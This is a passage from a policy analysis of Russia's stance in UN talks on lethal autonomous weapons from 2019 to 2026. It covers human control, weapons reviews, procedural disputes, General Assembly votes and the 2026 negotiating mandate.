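Russia replied to this kind of proposal on 26 March 2019, telling the GGE that any assessment of how "meaningful" control was would be purely subjective and that the concept could become a tool for narrow national interests. In November it added that such concepts were unrelated to law. It had been more open in 2017, when it accepted that the term might be useful to the discussion.

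The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. Moyes acknowledges that different actors have used the phrase differently, and Japan conceded that states had no common understanding of what form human control should take. A group of governments could also write a test that their own weapons would pass and their rivals' would fail.

But IHL depends on words like "excessive" and "feasible", which also call for judgement, and Russia thinks those need no modernizing. Drafters could also rely less on the adjective and more on limits that people can check, such as how long a weapon may operate and over what area. The ICRC notes that civilian standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars already include strict requirements on human supervision and deactivation. Russia (2021) later accepted that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make LAWS more predictable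 and promote compliance with IHL. The remaining disagreement was more about whether other states could insist on such limits than about whether they are useful.

### Who checks the weapons?

If each state chooses its own form of control, how well it reviews its own weapons matters a great deal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether that type of weapon is banned and whether people could use it lawfully under the conditions its makers expect.

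Autonomy makes this harder. Testers can measure how often a bullet lands within a certain distance of its target. For an autonomous weapon, Sanders explains, reviewers also have to assess whether the software identifies the right objects and can abort a strike when something else enters the danger area. There is no agreed pass mark, so each state must decide what level of performance counts as legal compliance. A review's result may also go out of date. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that an update or retraining that changes a weapon's behaviour should trigger a new review, because the weapon in use is no longer the one reviewers approved.

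Russia says it has a state-wide system that checks weapons at every stage of prototype development and during operation. Checks during operation could catch changes that appear in use, which is a real strength on paper, but outsiders have little evidence with which to verify the system. In the 2019 paper, Russia doesn't name the body responsible, explain how it tests autonomous functions or mention any weapon that failed. *No New Rules Needed*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, identifies a 2022 concept for the Russian armed forces' development and use of AI weapons as one of two key domestic documents that reflect Russia's principles. The concept gives some indication of Russia's intentions, but it isn't evidence of how a review turned out.

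In its 2024 reply to the UN, Russia defended its refusal of a mandatory review mechanism by correctly noting that Article 36 does not prescribe how states must conduct a review or require them to publish the results. Governments also have good reasons to keep weapons data secret. Russia did not object to states voluntarily exchanging good practice, provided that national security and trade secrets were protected.

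Japan had suggested a fairly modest alternative in 2019, in which states would report on how they observe Article 36 through the CCW's existing annual reports. They could have described their procedures without revealing how any particular weapon performed. The ICRC also wanted more openness, but warned that even robust reviews could not replace agreed limits on autonomy. Reviewers apply existing law, and if it doesn't specify how much human control a weapon needs, each state's reviewers have to decide for themselves.

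### The Protocol and the fact-finding commission

In paragraph 8, Russia called for more states to join Additional Protocol I and for existing parties to withdraw their reservations, rather than for a new review mechanism. This had some merit because the United States, India and Israel were all outside the Protocol in 2019, and joining would have made Article 36 a treaty obligation for them. It would also have required nothing new of Russia, which was already a party.

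Seven months later, Russia reduced its commitments under the Protocol. An executive order of 16 October 2019 withdrew its acceptance of the International Fact-Finding Commission, which can investigate alleged serious violations of IHL. The Soviet Union had accepted the commission's competence in advance, in relation to any other state that did the same. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the withdrawal of the declaration to Protocol Additional* (2019) dates Russia's note to Switzerland, which keeps the treaty's records, to 22 October, while the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2019) gives 23 October.

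Moscow's explanation was that the commission had not worked effectively in almost thirty years, that nobody had used it for its intended purpose, and that most parties to the Protocol had never recognised its competence. The Russian Foreign Ministry added that Russia remained bound by the Protocol and could still consent to cooperate with the commission in individual cases.

The withdrawal broke no rule and did not formally contradict paragraph 8, which urges other states to drop their reservations. A reservation excludes or changes a treaty obligation for the state that makes it, whereas the Soviet declaration under Article 90 accepted an additional, optional obligation. The withdrawal is harder to reconcile with paragraph 10, where Russia relies on faithful implementation to answer concerns about LAWS. An unused commission was a weak check on compliance, but after October 2019 it needed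 Russia's consent to investigate another state's allegation of a serious violation by Russia.

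## How was the paper received, and how has Russia opposed a treaty since?

Russia's 2019 paper attracted little direct comment. Digital Watch outlined its legal argument, and a few accounts of the March session mention its claims about human error and national discretion. Most published criticism was about how Russia behaved in the meetings. Much of it comes from Ray Acheson, who reported on the talks for Reaching Critical Will, part of a women's peace organisation that campaigns for a ban. Acheson's reports are detailed but written from a campaigner's point of view.

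### The disputes of March 2019

In *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*, Acheson (2019) blames Russia alone for cutting the year's formal meetings from ten days to seven. The Chair made up the difference with three days of informal sessions, according to *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute yearbook. Acheson says Russia refused to join any of the informal consultations, so the extra time probably did little to settle its objections.

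On the opening morning, 25 March, Russia delayed the start of the meeting for 45 minutes because it thought the programme gave too much time to human control. Several delegations defended the programme, but the Chair eventually shortened that part. Russia's objection was consistent with its paper, which accepted human control but left its form to each state. A long discussion of the subject mainly helped states that wanted a common standard instead.

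Other governments shared parts of Russia's view. Britain and the United States also expected autonomous weapons to be more accurate, Israel also wanted to leave the forms of control to each state, and Australia doubted that "human control" was a useful term. Acheson lists Australia, Israel, South Korea and the United States as the only states that had joined Russia in opposing every proposed measure, including a non-binding declaration. But when Russia and South Korea suggested separating lethal weapons from non-lethal ones, the United States sided with Austria, Ireland, Mexico and others, who said that lethality depends on a weapon's effects. Most participants wanted new law, by Acheson's count, and 28 governments wanted a complete ban.

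The Group of Governmental Experts (2019) published a summary of the year's discussions, written from the point of view of its Chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia. He seldom said which states held a given view, but his wording gives a rough idea of how much support Russia's ideas had.

| Idea in Russia's paper | How the Chair recorded it |
|---|---|
| IHL applies fully to LAWS | Delegations in general reaffirmed it |
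| Existing law is sufficient | The view of "other delegations", after "some" who saw possible challenges for IHL |
| No further legal measures are needed | "Some" held this |
| Autonomy could reduce errors and civilian harm | "A few delegations" argued this |
| An operator or system must be able to intervene | "Several" tied human control to this; others said that every weapon passes a point where nobody can intervene |
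| The talks should cover only fully autonomous systems | Not listed as a view; delegations stressed how hard it is to separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous systems |

"Some" and "a few" are not vote counts, and a few states can include those with the largest weapons programmes. Still, only one idea in the table had general support, and nobody had disputed it.

### How "human control" left the August report

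The group met again on 20 and 21 August to agree its report. According to Acheson, Russia arrived with a long list of changes. It wanted to delete references to human control, ethics and morality, and to any international law other than international humanitarian law. It also wanted the group to discuss particular weapons systems instead of "emerging technologies", the term used in the group's mandate. The final session ended at 3:08 a.m. on 22 August.

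The report does not mention the concept of human control, although earlier reports did. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, names the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom as the main objectors to it. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute its removal to American insistence. The two accounts are compatible, and both suggest that Russia would have had a harder time removing the phrase on its own. France's objection was the oddest, because its armed forces minister had said that year that France would not let a machine escape "any form of human control".

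States did agree on an eleventh guiding principle, under which human–machine interaction "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages of the life cycle" and should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with international law. This wording suited Russia's view that people can control a weapon in different ways and well before it fires. But the principle does not leave the choice to each state, and under it states should consider the operational context and the weapon's capabilities when they decide how much interaction is needed. The CCW's parties adopted all eleven principles in November.

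During one late-night session in August, Russia repeatedly insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS. It argued that many existing weapons already have some autonomy and that this is not necessarily a problem. The claim frustrated other delegations, and Acheson called it "rather surreal". It is consistent with Russia's wish to keep existing weapons out of the talks, but hard to reconcile with Russia's March paper, which defined LAWS by full autonomy.

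### From silence on a treaty to open rejection

Russia claimed in the 2019 paper that existing law is enough. That claim naturally leads to opposing a treaty on LAWS, but none of the paper's ten paragraphs mentions a proposed one.

In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, a working paper dated 27 September 2021, Russia said it was "against developing a legally binding international instrument on LAWS within the GGE". It also opposed a moratorium on the weapons or on the technologies used to make them, and thought it premature even to discuss negotiating rules of conduct. Later in the paper, Russia called moving the subject to other forums "counterproductive", so its opposition was not limited to a treaty negotiated within the GGE.

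Much of the 2021 paper repeats the 2019 one, including the passages on operators' errors, national discretion over control and weapons reviews. Three differences are worth noting:

- Russia no longer described the existing weapons it wanted to protect as "highly automated". It now called them systems "with a high degree of autonomy", which blurs the line it had drawn in 2019 between these weapons and LAWS.
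- It said more about responsibility. The official who gives the weapon its tasks and orders its use is responsible for that use and should have adequate knowledge and skills. Developers and producers can also bear responsibility.
- It accepted that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could be useful, though it did not propose to make any of them compulsory.

In December 2021 the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, one of the periodic meetings at which the parties review the whole convention, gave the group a new mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). The group could draw on the example of the CCW's existing protocols, but the parties did not tell it to negotiate a new one.

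### Observers, votes and the choice of forum, 2022–2025

Dozens of states submitted detailed proposals for the group's 2022 meetings under that mandate, but the report it adopted in July contained no prohibitions or regulations. Stop Killer Robots' campaign statement *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022) blames a "Russian led deadlock" and says that every proposal except Russia's included prohibitions.

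From 2023, disputes at the CCW's annual meetings increasingly concerned procedure. That November, Russia objected to the participation of observers, which include campaign groups and international organisations. The parties then held the whole meeting informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. Writing for the same organisation, Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that a year later Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, and the parties again met informally. In 2025 the parties agreed in advance on a shortened format, skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes.

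The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so Russia could not block anything there. It voted against all three of the Assembly's resolutions on LAWS in these years:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (December 2023) | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62 (December 2024) | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 80/57 (December 2025) | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the third, in which the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations".

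In explaining its second vote, Russia (2024) said it thought the sponsors wanted to start parallel talks in New York and so undermine the Geneva group, which already included "all key States" researching and using the technology. Russia complained that the draft dwelt on the dangers of LAWS and gave too much weight to ethics and human rights. It also repeated its 2019 claim that such weapons could outperform human operators. It opposed "artificial deadlines" and any attempt to prejudge the outcome of the talks.

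Russia had a point about the forum, since the main military powers already meet in the CCW and a treaty they refuse to join would not bind them. But Russia can also block decisions in the CCW, which it cannot do in the Assembly. Its procedural objections had disrupted the previous year's CCW meeting, and they disrupted the next one a week later.

### The September 2026 report

In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to draft elements of a possible instrument without prejudging what kind it would be. The decisive talks took place in the week of 31 August 2026. On the final day, 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that diplomats were unsure whether there would be any agreement. The group nevertheless adopted its report by consensus that day, its Chair later told the committee preparing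 the Review Conference (United Nations, 2026).

Paragraph 25 of the report contains a working description of LAWS that went against Russia's 2019 approach. Before its adoption, the Chair put on record how the group understood it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Chair said the description depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. The description would therefore apparently cover a drone or a munition that selects its own targets, both of which Russia had tried to exclude. It is provisional and does not bind states in later talks.

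Russia and the United States had more success elsewhere in the text. *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), from the Ukrainian news outlet NV, relays a Washington Post report that the two countries' representatives had removed provisions on ethics and oversight. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the negotiations. Although the headline calls the text an agreement, the group was drafting non-binding elements for possible later use. The deletions still mattered because they left supporters of a treaty with less agreed language to take into the next round.

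Turkey, like Russia and the United States, was sceptical. It told the same session that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that references to control and human judgement created no legal standards beyond existing IHL. Russia had been making essentially the same argument about legal standards since 2019.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol and finishing the talks by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026.

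The dispute began the week before, at two annual meetings on the CCW's existing protocols, both of which ended without adopting an agenda. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia would agree to proceed only if observers spoke in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any state party complained of a breach, the whole segment would have to stop. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but he quotes Russia's reasons directly. Russia complained that the European Union had "continued to abuse its status as an observer" to politicise the discussion. The EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland replied that the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United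 States also objected.

On 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The conference did get to the substance later in the week, partly in closed meetings. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the fullest account of how the text changed, some of it from conversations in the hallways:

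1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all its operative parts. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon a new draft suggested a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Over the following hours this became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
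4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. This is hearsay, though it fits the final changes. The seven states' proposal also combined a deadline with a predetermined result, and Russia had publicly objected to both in 2024. Russia accepted a date of 2028 once the result was no longer predetermined.

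The 2021 and 2023 mandates help show how much the new wording changed. A United Nations (2025) report on that year's CCW meeting reproduces the 2023 mandate.

| Year | What the parties asked for |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

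The word "elaborate" had therefore appeared in these talks before, but since 2023 the states' task has changed from producing elements of an instrument to producing the instrument itself. The word doesn't rule out a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. But that resolution called for a convention, while the 2026 mandate does not specify whether the instrument will be binding or prohibit anything. Any party can still block the text in 2028 or prevent it from becoming a protocol.

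ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed less favourably. Campaigners were much more critical, and Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross had already urged governments to prepare a parallel process, modelled on the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia could not veto a treaty made that way, though it could refuse to join.

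### Why does Russia oppose a treaty?

The usual explanation is that Russia wants to develop these weapons freely. ABC News reported that Russia, like the United States and other leading developers, wants "a freer hand", and Acheson gave much the same explanation in 2019. This explanation fits Russia's narrow definition, its defence of existing weapons and its opposition to a moratorium on the underlying technology. The war in Ukraine has probably strengthened this motive, but Russia had already taken most of these positions before the full-scale invasion of 2022.

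That explanation is incomplete, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, and Russia could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. Its resistance suggests that it also worries a treaty would affect it as a non-member, since other states might treat the weapons as illegitimate, refuse to buy them or press Russia to follow the same rules.

Russia may also oppose a treaty to protect its arms sales, since its arms industry was already advertising autonomous weapons in 2017. The evidence for this motive is weaker. In its 2021 paper, Russia wanted to discuss export controls in separate talks and warned against decisions that could hinder technological progress, but a government concerned only with its own armed forces might have written the same things.

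A third explanation is Russia's desire for status. In *Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems* (2022), Anna Nadibaidze, who studies Russian policy on military AI, argued that two parts of Russia's view of itself as a great power guide its position: its promotion of a world with several centres of power, and its demand for recognition as an equal participant in global affairs. This helps explain why Russia so highly values the CCW, where the "key States" meet and nothing passes without its consent. The other delegations sometimes gave Russia this recognition. In August 2019, by Acheson's account, the Chair put the draft on a screen and tracked Russia's changes to every paragraph, but dismissed a question from Ireland and South Africa about a deleted passage on bias.

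Russia's desire for status also explains the quarrel over observers better than weapons development does, since limiting the EU's speaking time doesn't protect any weapon. But resentment of public criticism over Ukraine may be enough to explain that quarrel. Russia's opposition to a treaty seems to come more from wanting freedom to develop weapons. If it had mainly wanted recognition, it might have accepted modest rules that it had helped to write, but in 2021 it thought it was too early to discuss even rules of conduct.
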